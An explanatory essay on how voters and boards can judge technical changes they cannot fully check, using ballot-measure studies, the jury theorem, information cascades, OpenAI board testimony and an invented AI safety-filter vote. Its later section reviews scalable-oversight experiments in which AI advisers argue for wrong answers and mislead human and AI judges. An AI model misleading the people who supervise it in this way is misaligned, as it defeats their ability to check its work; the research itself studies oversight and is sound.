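Polling by Klaus and colleagues suggests that Californians often vote no on measures they find confusing. *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, by Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins, looked for this habit in a real vote. Proposition 7, on the California ballot in November 2008, would have required utilities to get half their energy from renewable sources by 2025. Student volunteers interviewed 1,002 people leaving polling places in San Diego. They first asked whether people wanted utilities to use much more renewable energy even if electricity cost more. Several minutes later, after questions on other subjects, they asked how people had voted.

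Of those who wanted more renewable energy, 35.7% had voted against the measure, while only 12.5% of those who didn't want it had voted in favour. About 12% of the people interviewed had skipped the measure. The pattern suggests that people may have voted no when in doubt, but it doesn't prove this, because somebody could support renewable energy and still think the measure was a bad way to get it.

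The interviewers also asked three factual questions. Only 2.4% of voters got all three right, and more than 34% got none. The better-informed voters were no more likely to vote in line with what they had said they wanted. Burnett and colleagues warn against reading too much into this. Some voters may have learned the facts, made up their minds and then forgotten them. Also, only about 17 of the 717 people in the main analysis got all three right, so the study could have missed even a sizeable difference.

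### Following trusted groups

A voter who can't judge a measure may still know who supports and who opposes it. Political scientists call such information a cue. In 1988 Californians voted on five complicated, competing insurance measures. The Los Angeles Times' *Nader’s Proposal Is Sole Insurance Plan Favored* lists their sponsors, who included trial lawyers, the insurance industry and the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader. According to the Los Angeles Times' *STATE ELECTION RETURNS*, only Nader's passed.

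Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, surveyed voters who had faced these measures and found that badly informed people could use cues to vote much as better-informed people did. The useful cue was the insurance industry's position, which many voters treated as a reason to vote the other way. The last two columns below give the difference in support, in percentage points, between people who knew little about the measures and people who knew more and also knew the industry's position.

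| Measure and main sponsor | Voted yes | Difference if they knew the industry's position | Difference if they did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, trial lawyers | 41.0% | 0.5 | 27.8 |
| 101, a legislator and an insurance executive | 13.3% | 2.4 | 7.7 |
| 103, Ralph Nader | 51.1% | 0.6 | 49.4 |
| 104, insurance industry | 25.3% | 0.0 | 17.8 |
| 106, insurance industry | 46.7% | 2.0 | 34.8 |

These figures somewhat overstate how well the cue worked. The survey asked which measures would do certain things, and people got credit for leaving a box blank when blank was the correct answer. People who guessed or skipped questions could therefore count as well informed. Scoring only the boxes people ticked, with a penalty for wrong ones, raises the differences in the third column to between 3 and 8 points. The differences for people without the cue are still much larger, between 11 and 36 points.

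Burnett and colleagues found no such benefit from knowing that the electricity companies opposed Proposition 7, but the two studies used different standards. Lupia compared badly informed voters with better-informed ones, who may also have voted against their own interests. Burnett and colleagues compared each person's vote with that person's stated preference. Neither method measures exactly how a fully informed voter would vote.

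Cues work only if the group giving the advice understands the measure and voters know what the group wants. Burnett and colleagues, drawing on work by Lupia and McCubbins, add that penalties for lying, ways to check claims and disclosure of campaign spending can give voters more reason to trust a cue.

AI safeguards often fail the second condition. A voter could learn that OpenAI supported California's chatbot law but be unable to tell whether the company wanted strict rules or thought these would cost it little. For the invented filter, advice from a chemistry teachers' association would help voters judge the harm of refusals, but probably not how to stop a poisoner.

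A cue can also seem informative when it isn't. In 1976, President Ford bit into a tamale without removing the husk. The political scientist Samuel Popkin argued that Mexican American voters had good reason to take this as a sign that Ford didn't understand them. Bartels replies in *How smart is the American voter?* that nobody knows whether the inference was correct.

### Estimating how informed people would have voted

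In a 1996 study, Bartels estimated how Americans would have voted in the six presidential elections from 1972 to 1992 if they had been fully informed. He worked out how well-informed people of each age, income, religion and so on had voted, and used this to predict how less-informed people with similar backgrounds would vote if they knew more. By his estimate, their actual choices fell about halfway between these informed votes and votes cast by coin toss.

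Bartels estimated that the average voter's probability of choosing a given candidate was about ten percentage points away from what it would have been if the voter were informed. These errors did not cancel out over millions of voters, as independent errors almost entirely would have. Incumbent presidents did almost five points better than they would have with informed voters, and Democratic candidates did almost two points better, while many elections are closer than that.

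The method assumes that people would vote like their better-informed neighbours if they knew as much. But people who follow politics closely may also differ in personality and values, which could explain part of the gap. Presidential candidates have party labels, from which even inattentive voters can learn a good deal. A proposal to change a filter has no such label, so the errors could be larger.

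### The moratorium that a voter missed

On 22 May 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a large budget bill by a single vote. One clause would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. On 3 June, Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, wrote that she hadn't known about the clause and would have voted no if she had, PolitiFact and the Washington Examiner reported. If she had voted no and no other votes had changed, the bill would have failed.

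At a House hearing on AI two days later, Marjorie Taylor Greene said she had thought she was voting on taxes, energy and border security, according to MeriTalk. The bill was just over 1,000 pages long (Fox News, *Marjorie Taylor Greene warns GOP members opposing DOGE cuts*), and she has complained that members receive the full text very late (Latin Times, *Marjorie Taylor Greene Admits She Didn’t Read Trump Spending Bill*).

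The only evidence of what Greene knew in May is her own account. If it is accurate, she didn't need technical expertise to avoid the mistake. Once she knew about the clause, she could describe its effect in a sentence and say why she opposed it. She only needed to ask one question before the vote, such as whether the bill would change what states may do about AI.

The Senate later voted on the clause separately and removed it by 99 votes to 1, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). This doesn't show that the House would have voted the same way on the clause alone, because the senators were different people and the clause had by then drawn weeks of public criticism. Still, a separate vote makes it hard for voters to miss what they are voting on.

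### Why asking people whether they understand fails

A 2002 study by the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil shows why the chair can't rely on asking the directors whether they understood the change. Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, because many had discovered while writing that they couldn't explain the device.

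Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. They found much less of it, or none, when they asked about the capitals of countries, the plots of films or how to carry out a procedure. People usually know whether they can name a capital, but they easily mistake knowing what a device does for knowing how it works. A director who knows that a filter blocks dangerous questions may similarly feel that she understands how it does so.

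People also overestimate how well they understand public policy. In 2013 Philip Fernbach and colleagues asked Americans to explain, step by step, how policies such as a flat tax or a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions would work. After trying, people rated their understanding lower. Their opinions also became more moderate, which did not happen when people listed reasons for their opinions instead.

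Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated the experiments in 2021 with more people. Ratings of understanding fell again, but opinions didn't become more moderate. So asking directors to explain a change is a good way to show them what they don't know, but it may not change how they vote. Some will need a better explanation, or more time, before they can act on what they learned.

### Testing understanding before the vote

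The most useful test questions ask what the change will do. The interviewers in San Diego asked what percentage of energy Proposition 7 would require from renewable sources, which a voter could forget and still vote sensibly. For the filter, a director could answer questions like these:

| Question | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|
| A student asks why nobody should mix bleach and ammonia. What does the present filter do, and what would the new one do? | The director doesn't know which requests the change affects |
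| Which kinds of question would the new filter still block? | The director thinks the change is larger or smaller than it is |
| In which languages did the engineer test it? | The director assumes that the tests covered every user |
| How many of the newly allowed questions will come from people who mean harm? | The director has mistaken an estimate for a fact, since nobody knows |
| If the new filter fails, how would the company find out? | The director is relying on a warning that may never come |

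The chair could also show the directors ten real requests that the present filter blocks and ask whether the new one would allow each of them. A director who guesses every answer has about a 5% chance of getting at least eight right, but if all nine directors guessed, there would be a 40% chance that at least one of them would score that well. The test should therefore allow "don't know" as an answer and score it above a wrong one. A director who realizes she doesn't know can ask, abstain or wait, while one who is confidently wrong will probably vote anyway.

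Who writes the questions also matters. In the Tornado Cash vote, a token holder could have answered every question about the description correctly and still missed the hidden function. Whoever writes the test should examine the change itself and include at least one question that the proposer's description doesn't answer. California has a similar safeguard for its ballot measures, as a comment under *Be Careful What You Vote For* points out: a neutral legislative analyst, rather than the proposer, prepares the plain-language summary.

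#### Explaining the change in their own words

Multiple-choice questions can give the answer away, so the directors should also write a short explanation. The chair could ask them to follow one dangerous question through the system, first with the current filter and then with the new one, and say at each step what would stop it. Doctors use a similar check, called teach-back, in which patients describe a treatment in their own words.

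Two people should separately mark the explanations against a list of points they agreed beforehand, without knowing how each director intends to vote. Otherwise a marker who supports the change may be generous to directors who also support it. The list should leave out technical vocabulary, because a director can repeat "classifier threshold" without knowing what lowering it does, and some directors may understand the effect without ever having heard the term.

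#### Comparing votes with scores

The chair can then hold a nonbinding vote and compare it with the scores. If the directors who understood the change mostly oppose it and the others mostly support it, the others might change their minds if they knew more. But on a board of nine, this evidence is weak. Suppose one of the four high scorers supports the change and four of the five low scorers do. A gap at least that large in that direction would arise by chance about one time in six.

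A citizens' panel of 1,000 people would give much clearer results, but high scorers might still differ from low scorers in other ways, as in Bartels' study. Chemists on the panel, for example, would probably score well, but they might also be more comfortable with risk. A better method is to give a randomly chosen half of the panel the full briefing before the trial vote and the other half the same briefing afterwards. Because the split is random, a clear difference between the two halves' votes would probably come from the briefing.

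The chair can also compare each vote with what that director said she wanted, as Burnett and colleagues did. For example, a director who said that one dangerous answer is as bad as 50,000 refusals should vote against the full relaxation, and one who said 1,000 should vote for it. If either does the opposite, the chair should ask why. The director may have misunderstood the estimates, voted no out of caution, or had a good reason that the figure leaves out.

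The company could estimate voter reliability more directly than these scores do by showing the directors past changes whose effects it now knows, without revealing what happened, and counting how often they choose correctly. It should count sound and harmful changes separately, since a director who approves everything will look good if most past changes were sound. Twenty cases are too few to tell a director whose vote helps the board from one whose vote harms it, because a director who gets 12 right could have a true reliability anywhere from about 0.36 to 0.81 (95% confidence interval).

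#### What to do about low scores

It is safer to treat a low score as a fault in the briefing than to exclude the directors who fail the test, because exclusion would let whoever writes the questions choose who votes. If six of nine directors wrongly think that the engineer tested the filter in every language, the chair should correct the briefing and test the directors again before the vote.

The ballot can also help, since every voter sees it when choosing. Burnett and colleagues want ballot summaries to resemble the nutrition labels on food, which people can use without studying chemistry. They cite Oregon's ballot, which describes the effect of a yes vote in 25 words and the effect of a no vote in another 25. On the filter ballot, the yes entry could state that the chatbot would answer about 20,000 additional harmless questions a month and between 0.5 and 8 additional dangerous ones,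 and that the engineer tested only in English.

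## Checking an explanation that comes from one person

A director who passes the chair's test may still vote for a harmful change, because the engineer chose most of what she knows about it. This can happen even if the engineer doesn't intend to mislead anyone.

### How a true account can mislead

The person explaining a change chooses which facts to present. The engineer might tell the board that the relaxed filter caught all 300 dangerous test questions, without adding that every question was in English. The statement would be true, but a director who heard it would have no particular reason to ask how the filter handles questions in Portuguese.

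The choice of comparison can also affect how voters see the risk. Suppose users ask 1,000 dangerous questions a month. The present filter misses one of them, and the relaxed filter would miss three. The engineer could report that the filter's success rate would fall from 99.9% to 99.7%, or that the number of dangerous answers would triple. In a 1982 study, Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery gave patients a better chance of living five years, but 10 in 100 died during the operation or soon after it. In one version of the experiment, 18% of people chose radiation when told how many patients survived, and 44% did when the same results were given as deaths. The wording influenced doctors about as much as patients, so knowing the subject well is little protection.

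Finally, the explainer often decides which options reach the ballot. Suppose relaxing the filter fully would avoid 20,000 refusals a month, and relaxing it slightly would avoid 8,000. The engineer's best estimate is that the full relaxation would add 2 dangerous answers a month and the slight one 0.5. One director thinks a dangerous answer is as bad as 9,000 refusals. For her, the slight relaxation is equivalent to avoiding 8,000 − 0.5 × 9,000 = 3,500 refusals, and the full one to avoiding 20,000 − 2 × 9,000 = 2,000. She prefers the slight relaxation, but if the engineer offers only the full relaxation or the present filter, she will vote for the full relaxation.

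The economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed the power of writing the only proposal in 1978. The person who writes it can go well beyond what voters want, as long as voters like the existing arrangement even less. An engineer who dwells on how badly the present filter treats students can therefore propose a larger change that voters will still accept.

### When directors copy the engineer

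A board of nine independent directors who are each right 60% of the time will reach the right majority decision 73% of the time, according to the jury theorem. If they all copy an engineer who is also right 60% of the time, the board is right only 60% of the time, the same as a single director.

Directors usually think for themselves at least a little. Suppose each copies the engineer with probability one half and otherwise judges alone, with a reliability of 0.6.

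1. When the engineer is right, a director votes correctly if she copies (0.5) or if she judges alone and gets it right (0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3). Her probability of voting correctly is 0.8, and a majority of nine such directors is right 98.0% of the time.
2. When the engineer is wrong, she votes correctly only if she judges alone and gets it right, which has a probability of 0.3. A majority of nine is then right 9.9% of the time.
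3. The engineer is right 60% of the time and wrong 40% of the time, so the board is right 0.6 × 98.0% + 0.4 × 9.9% = 62.8% of the time, or about 63%.

Each director is still right 60% of the time, since 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, so testing the directors one by one on past changes would not reveal the copying. The chair would have to check whether they tend to get the same cases wrong.

| Probability that a voter copies | Majority of 9 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
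|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 98% |
| 1/4 | 69% | 66% |
| 1/2 | 63% | 60% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |

Adding voters can stop helping even when they copy the engineer fairly rarely. If they copy more than one time in six, each voter is right less than half the time when the engineer is wrong, so a very large group will almost always repeat the engineer's mistakes.

Copying the engineer can still be sensible. If the engineer were right 90% of the time, a board that simply copied would be too, compared with 73% if it decided alone. But directors who can't check the engineer's claims may not know whether the engineer is right 90% of the time or 60%.

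#### Following a leader with some judgement

In *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (1994), Estlund argued that voters' errors can still be independent when the voters are influenced by an opinion leader, someone whose view others tend to adopt. Under some conditions, deferring to a leader can even make both the individual voters and the group more reliable.

If nine directors each consulted a different engineer, they would all be influenced by someone, but their errors could still be independent. If they all consult the same engineer, their errors are independent once the engineer has spoken, and every director then has the same reliability, either 0.8 or 0.3. That independence doesn't help the board much, because nobody knows beforehand which reliability it will be.

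The board does much better if its directors can sometimes tell when the engineer is wrong, even if they understand the filter less well than the engineer does. Suppose they copy the engineer half the time when the engineer is right but only one time in ten when the engineer is wrong, perhaps because questioning tends to expose a bad account. Their reliability is then 0.8 when the engineer is right and 0.54 when the engineer is wrong, and the board is right about 83% of the time. That is ten percentage points better than if they had ignored the engineer, even though the engineer is no more reliable than they are.

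#### Information cascades

Directors also copy each other. In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how sensible people can follow the first few members of their group into a mistake. Economists call this an information cascade.

Suppose each director has independently formed a view that has a 0.6 probability of being right, and they announce their votes in turn. The first votes for what she thinks. If the second disagrees, the evidence is evenly balanced, and we can assume he sticks to his own view. But if the first two agree, the third should vote with them even if she privately disagrees, because their two judgements outweigh her one. The others then can't infer her private view from her vote, so the fourth director is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him.

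The first two directors are both wrong 16% of the time, and the other seven then follow them. Overall, the board is right about 69% of the time, compared with 73% if the directors vote in secret. A group of 101 people would also be right about 69% of the time, compared with 98% if they voted in secret.

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt produced cascades in a laboratory in 1997. Participants had to guess which of two urns the experimenters were using. Each privately saw one ball drawn from that urn, and they announced their guesses in turn. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where the order of the draws made them possible, and some led the group to the wrong urn.

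A unanimous show of hands may therefore rest on just two people's opinions. This also makes a cascade fragile, since one new piece of evidence, such as a failed test, can reasonably change the whole group's vote. The chair can avoid most of the problem by asking directors to write down their votes before anyone speaks, though this doesn't reduce the engineer's influence.

### What OpenAI's board was told

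OpenAI's board had to oversee a company whose technology most directors could not check, and it relied heavily on the chief executive, Sam Altman, for information. The company also had a deployment safety board, an internal panel that reviewed new models before release. Outsiders know about the dealings between them partly from journalists' interviews with insiders and partly from sworn testimony in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now owns a competitor. A federal court in Oakland heard the case in April and May 2026.

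Helen Toner, an OpenAI director when the company launched ChatGPT in November 2022, testified at trial that she found out about the launch from screenshots on Twitter (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). She said she wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board not being well informed. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the board had been extremely concerned about the lack of communication, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

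According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an account by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, Altman told the board that winter that the safety panel had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4, the company's next model. Toner reportedly asked for the documents after a meeting in December 2022 and found that the panel had approved only one. The two features without approval were reportedly the most controversial ones, which let users adapt the model to specific tasks and deployed it as a personal assistant.

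Toner only had to find out whether the panel had approved the two features, not how dangerous they were. To do that, she needed access to the paperwork more than a technical education.

Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, also released a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the safety panel had evaluated it. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified about the release, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She said the model itself didn't pose a huge risk, but OpenAI needed safety processes it could be sure people were following. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, reportedly heard about the release from an employee as she left a board meeting. Altman reportedly hadn't mentioned it in many hours of briefings.

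A similar problem arose among the company's executives in 2023. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go to the safety panel. When a lawyer asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no, according to Peters' *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (2026). Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer, and found that his account didn't match Altman's. To be safe, she made sure the panel reviewed the model.

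Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk's lawyer went further when questioning an expert witness, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. If this was the model Murati meant, as earlier reporting suggests, her testimony contradicts the lawyer's claim. The witness, a former law school dean, based his opinion on the assumption that the claim was true, so his evidence doesn't help settle what happened.

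The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Toner testified that the dismissal had no single cause but followed a pattern involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). In a 2024 podcast, when she was not under oath, she had accused him of "in some cases outright lying to the board" (Fortune, 2024). Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, confirmed in court that he had written a memo to the board alleging a consistent pattern of lying. But soon after the dismissal he supported Altman's return, to keep the company from being destroyed. Altman was back within five days, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

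#### The replies and the verdict

Altman told the court that he disagreed with testimony portraying him as dishonest and believed he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson. He said he felt bad about "the misunderstandings" with the board (Lopatto, 2026). According to Altman, the directors who fired him said only that he hadn't been consistently candid and refused to explain further.

OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. In a summary published in March 2024, the company said that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, but that concerns about product safety had not led to the firing (Fortune, 2024). An OpenAI representative has said that the disagreement over the legal department's advice was not a big deal. Murati called her criticism "completely management related", and she had wanted Altman to stay.

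At trial, a nine-member advisory jury decided unanimously, in less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed, according to Michigan Public (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the jury did not rule on the merits of his complaint and that his lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

Even on the facts least favourable to Altman, nobody has shown that these episodes caused any harm. They are useful here because they show how people found the discrepancies. Toner asked for a document, and Murati asked the person whose authority Altman had cited. McCauley's case is less encouraging, since she seems to have learned about India only because an employee chose to tell her. Dismissing the chief executive was a drastic remedy compared with asking such questions, and the board could not sustain it.

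### The undisclosed addition at Tornado Cash

The description of the 2023 Tornado Cash proposal said that it worked the same way as an earlier proposal and did not mention its extra function. Token holders who trusted the earlier proposal might therefore not have read the new code.

It is easier to check whether two proposals match than whether one is safe. Software can compare two texts and list every difference, and a person who doesn't understand the differences can at least ask about them. Somebody competent still has to work out what each difference does. If the engineer on the invented board says that the new filter is last year's version with a small adjustment, the directors should ask for a complete list of changes to the settings, training examples and other components.

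The number of voters may also have been falsely reassuring. Each token holder could assume that somebody else had read the code, just as each director may assume a colleague has questioned the engineer. If everybody assumes this, adding voters does not add scrutiny.

### Four checks for a voter who is not an expert

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. The novice can't judge the technical evidence directly, so Goldman considers indirect evidence: the arguments the experts make against each other, whether other experts agree with them, what qualified people think of them, their interests and biases, and their past record.

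A board that relies on one person's explanation is in a harder position than Goldman's novice, because nobody else is there to disagree. But it can use most of the same evidence. Credentials are the least useful evidence, since a highly qualified engineer can leave things out as easily as anyone else.

#### Ask for the original record

Goldman distinguishes claims that only experts can assess from claims that anyone can assess. A claim can move from one group to the other. When an astronomer predicts an eclipse, most people can't check the calculation, but on the day they can see whether the eclipse happens. If the astronomer's predictions keep coming true, they have good reason to trust the next one.

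The directors should therefore look for parts of the engineer's account that they can check without expertise. They can read the original test report to see how many tests the company ran, in which languages, and with what results. If the engineer says that a reviewer approved the change, they can read the approval and check that it covers this version of the filter. They can also compare the engineer's predictions about earlier changes with what happened.

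A report can be incomplete, particularly if the engineer wrote it. So the directors should get it from whoever keeps the records and ask whether any tests are missing. This would uncover the English-only testing even if the engineer had never thought about other languages.

#### Ask what the explainer stands to gain

Besides wanting fewer complaints, the engineer may get a bonus if more people use the product. Musk's lawyers raised the same kind of concern about Altman by pointing to his stakes in companies that did business with OpenAI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

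Altman's critics had interests too. Musk owns a competing company, Murati had founded another, and Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats after trying to remove Altman. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. The former law school dean estimated that Musk's side had paid him at least $300,000.

A statement from someone with a stake in the outcome can still be true, but the stake is a reason to look for confirmation. People are more believable when they say something that doesn't suit their side. Musk's lawyers called Campbell as a witness, but she conceded that the model released in India was not a huge risk and that she thought OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company. These concessions make the rest of her testimony more credible. The directors should likewise give more weight to a warning about the new filter from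 someone on the engineer's own team than to the same warning from a competitor.

The people who review a change should also not answer to the person who wants it. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman stepped down in 2024 from the OpenAI committee that oversees safety and can ask for a release to be delayed. The committee's chair would not say whether it had ever used that power.

#### Ask for the strongest objection

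A novice often can't follow a technical argument but may still notice whether an expert has answered an objection or changed the subject. Goldman thinks this is evidence, though he warns that a quick and fluent reply may only show that the expert is good at debating.

The chair could ask the engineer to write down the best argument against relaxing the filter and to name a colleague who finds it convincing. The chair should then ask that colleague whether the engineer has stated it fairly. In the invented case, the colleague might reply that the real worry is a user who splits one dangerous question into ten harmless ones, and that the engineer left this out. The directors can't judge how serious that is, but they can now ask whether anyone has tested it. If the engineer can't think of any objection to relaxing a filter on chemical weapons, the board should probably postpone the vote.

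#### Find a second person who can confirm the account

Goldman's most useful point for a board is that a second expert's agreement counts as evidence only if that expert might have disagreed. If someone believes whatever a guru says, true or false, their agreement with the guru adds no evidence. The nine directors who copy the engineer are an example.

Suppose that sound and harmful changes are equally common, and that the engineer and a second reviewer are each right 60% of the time. If the reviewer tests the filter separately and agrees with the engineer, the probability that the engineer is right rises from 60% to 69%. If the reviewer only reads the engineer's slides and finds them convincing, that probability may stay at 60%. So the directors should ask what the reviewer looked at before asking for an opinion.

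Sometimes the best person to ask is someone the explainer has cited, rather than a better expert. Altman had cited the legal department, so Murati asked the lawyer who ran it. If the engineer says that the security team has no concerns, a director can ask the head of that team without the engineer in the room. Researchers have compared one adviser with two in experiments, but a board can make this kind of check even when it has no second adviser.

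The nine directors can divide the four checks among themselves, but if one director makes them all, the others are again relying on one person's explanation. It is safer to give each check to two directors, who work separately and show the board the documents they found as well as their conclusions.

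## Giving voters opposing experts and time to question them

Someone whose job is to argue against the change has more reason to look for errors in the engineer's account than someone who only checks it. AI researchers have tested how much such an opponent helps, because people increasingly have to judge the work of AI systems that know more than they do. In their experiments, a judge hears either one adviser or two advisers who argue for opposite answers.

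### One adviser or two

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, asked judges to choose between two possible answers to questions about science-fiction stories they hadn't read. Advisers had the whole story and could show the judge short passages, which software marked as genuine. In some cases, two advisers defended opposite answers. In others, a single adviser defended an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. The 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debating team, took turns as advisers and judges.

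*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of questions with AI models as advisers, and also tested judges who had no adviser. The table shows how often the judges chose correctly.

| Experiment | No adviser | One adviser | Two opposed advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human judges and advisers | – | 74% | 84% |
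| Michael and colleagues, human judges and GPT-4 as adviser | – | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges and AI advisers | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI judges and advisers | 48% | 54% | 76% |

An opponent was most useful when the adviser was good at misleading people. Human advisers who defended the wrong answer without an opponent fooled the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 misled so poorly that judges were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%), so an opponent had little to expose. Khan and colleagues found that as advisers became more persuasive, AI judges became more accurate if they heard two opposing advisers but less accurate if they heard only one. A board therefore has particular reason to hear an opposing expert when its own engineer is persuasive.

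These judges saw only the parts of the story that their advisers showed them. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested AI judges on nine tasks. In six of them, the judges saw everything the advisers did. Two advisers were still better than one whose answer the researchers had assigned at random. But in those six tasks, which included mathematics and logic, two advisers were little or no better than none. In the other three, judges did best when they could read the source article. If the directors can understand the original test report, they should read it before they hear anyone argue about it.

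An engineer isn't assigned a side at random. When Kenton and colleagues let a single adviser choose which answer to defend, the judges were as easily convinced by wrong choices as by right ones. Adding an opponent made the judges much better at rejecting wrong choices but slightly worse at accepting right ones.

Adding an opponent can therefore make the decision less accurate if the adviser is usually right. In the experiment with human advisers, judges who heard one adviser were right 60% of the time when the adviser was wrong, which implies they were right about 88% of the time when the adviser was right. If the same rates apply to a director who hears only the engineer, and the engineer is right with probability *q*, the director is right with probability 0.60 + 0.28*q*. An engineer who is right 60% of the time would give the director 77% accuracy, compared with 84% for two advisers. The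 two methods are equally accurate when *q* is about 0.86, and above that the director does better without the opponent.

This is only a rough guide, since judges who knew their adviser was usually right would have trusted that adviser more. It also treats approving a harmful filter and rejecting a sound one as equally bad. A board that is more worried about approving a harmful filter may want an opposing expert even when its engineer is very reliable.

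### Results from 2025 and 2026

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people an AI adviser that was right 75% of the time and told them it was usually right. Half of them first read the adviser's arguments for both possible answers. They were no more accurate overall than the other half, but they did better on the questions the adviser got wrong. In a second study, people researched the adviser's answers online and became more confident in them, even the wrong ones. Directors who do their own research may likewise become more confident without becoming more accurate.

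Opposing advisers can help people who already hold strong views. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 68 people who either accepted or doubted mainstream views on Covid-19. Participants judged factual claims about Covid-19 correctly 70.1% of the time after hearing two opposing AI advisers and 60.0% of the time after hearing one. Among the doubters, the advantage of hearing two advisers was only 4.7 percentage points, which may have been due to chance.

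In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific topics that few people know about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of the participants began with a false belief about their topic. Hearing one AI adviser made no clear difference to the share of correct answers, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Hearing two opposing advisers raised the share from 41.3% to 57.6%, though more than 40% of answers were still wrong.

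They may have done worse than the judges in the story experiments because they had less to check the arguments against. Khan and colleagues warn that their results depend on evidence the judge can verify. Without marked passages from the story, a dishonest adviser could invent a version of it that supported the wrong answer.

The opponent also has to be better than the judge at finding mistakes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of AI models, each with a stronger model and a weaker judge, on coding and logic problems. One copy of the stronger model proposed an answer, and another acted as a critic that could agree or disagree. In three pairs, the critic reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, with almost no increase in the share of right answers rejected. In the other two,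 the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked fewer claims after the critic responded.

Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but *SLMJury* (2026) similarly reports that debates among small AI judges never beat the best judge taking part. If the board's critic can't test the filter, a debate may only give the directors more claims they can't check.

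### Style, speaking order and questions

Judges also respond to things unrelated to who is right. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read debates between AI models about who was guilty in a detective story. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to exploit common biases without changing the facts of the story. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average. They kept only rewritten speeches that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary speeches may have less effect.

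Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, and the truthful side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two, so part of the gap may come from differences between the stories. Among participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Telling people to focus on evidence might not make them more accurate, but directors lose little by asking which test result supports each claim.

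A true statement can mislead through its framing even when two sides debate, as *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out. The chair can reduce this risk by making both experts describe the filter's errors in the same units, such as dangerous answers per month.

Asking questions helped less than one might expect. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the two advisers. Elasky and colleagues found that a single independent critique gave most of the benefit, and that further rebuttals made no measurable difference. But Michael and colleagues traced a third of the mistakes in their two-adviser sessions to judges who stopped too early, either after one round or as soon as they changed their minds, before the other side could answer.

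None of these judges could order a new test or get a document from anyone except the advisers, but directors can. One OpenAI director, for example, asked for the safety panel's paperwork. Directors should probably use their question time mainly to ask for evidence, and wait for it before they vote.

### How Cambridge judged recombinant DNA research

In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, gave a group of residents much more time and power than the judges in these experiments had. Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join genes from different organisms and often grow the result in bacteria. Some scientists feared that a modified bacterium could escape and cause disease. National guidelines set four levels of precautions, from P1 to P4, the strictest, and Harvard's laboratory would work at P3. After two public hearings, the city council voted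 5 to 4 for a three-month pause in P3 and P4 experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported. The council also created the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to study the hazards.

A letter from the city manager, James Sullivan, explains how the city chose the board's members (City of Cambridge, 1976). Some people had wanted a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral residents, but Sullivan thought the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. Others had wanted a board of biologists, but he rejected this because the dispute was among scientists, and few who knew the subject would come without a fixed view.

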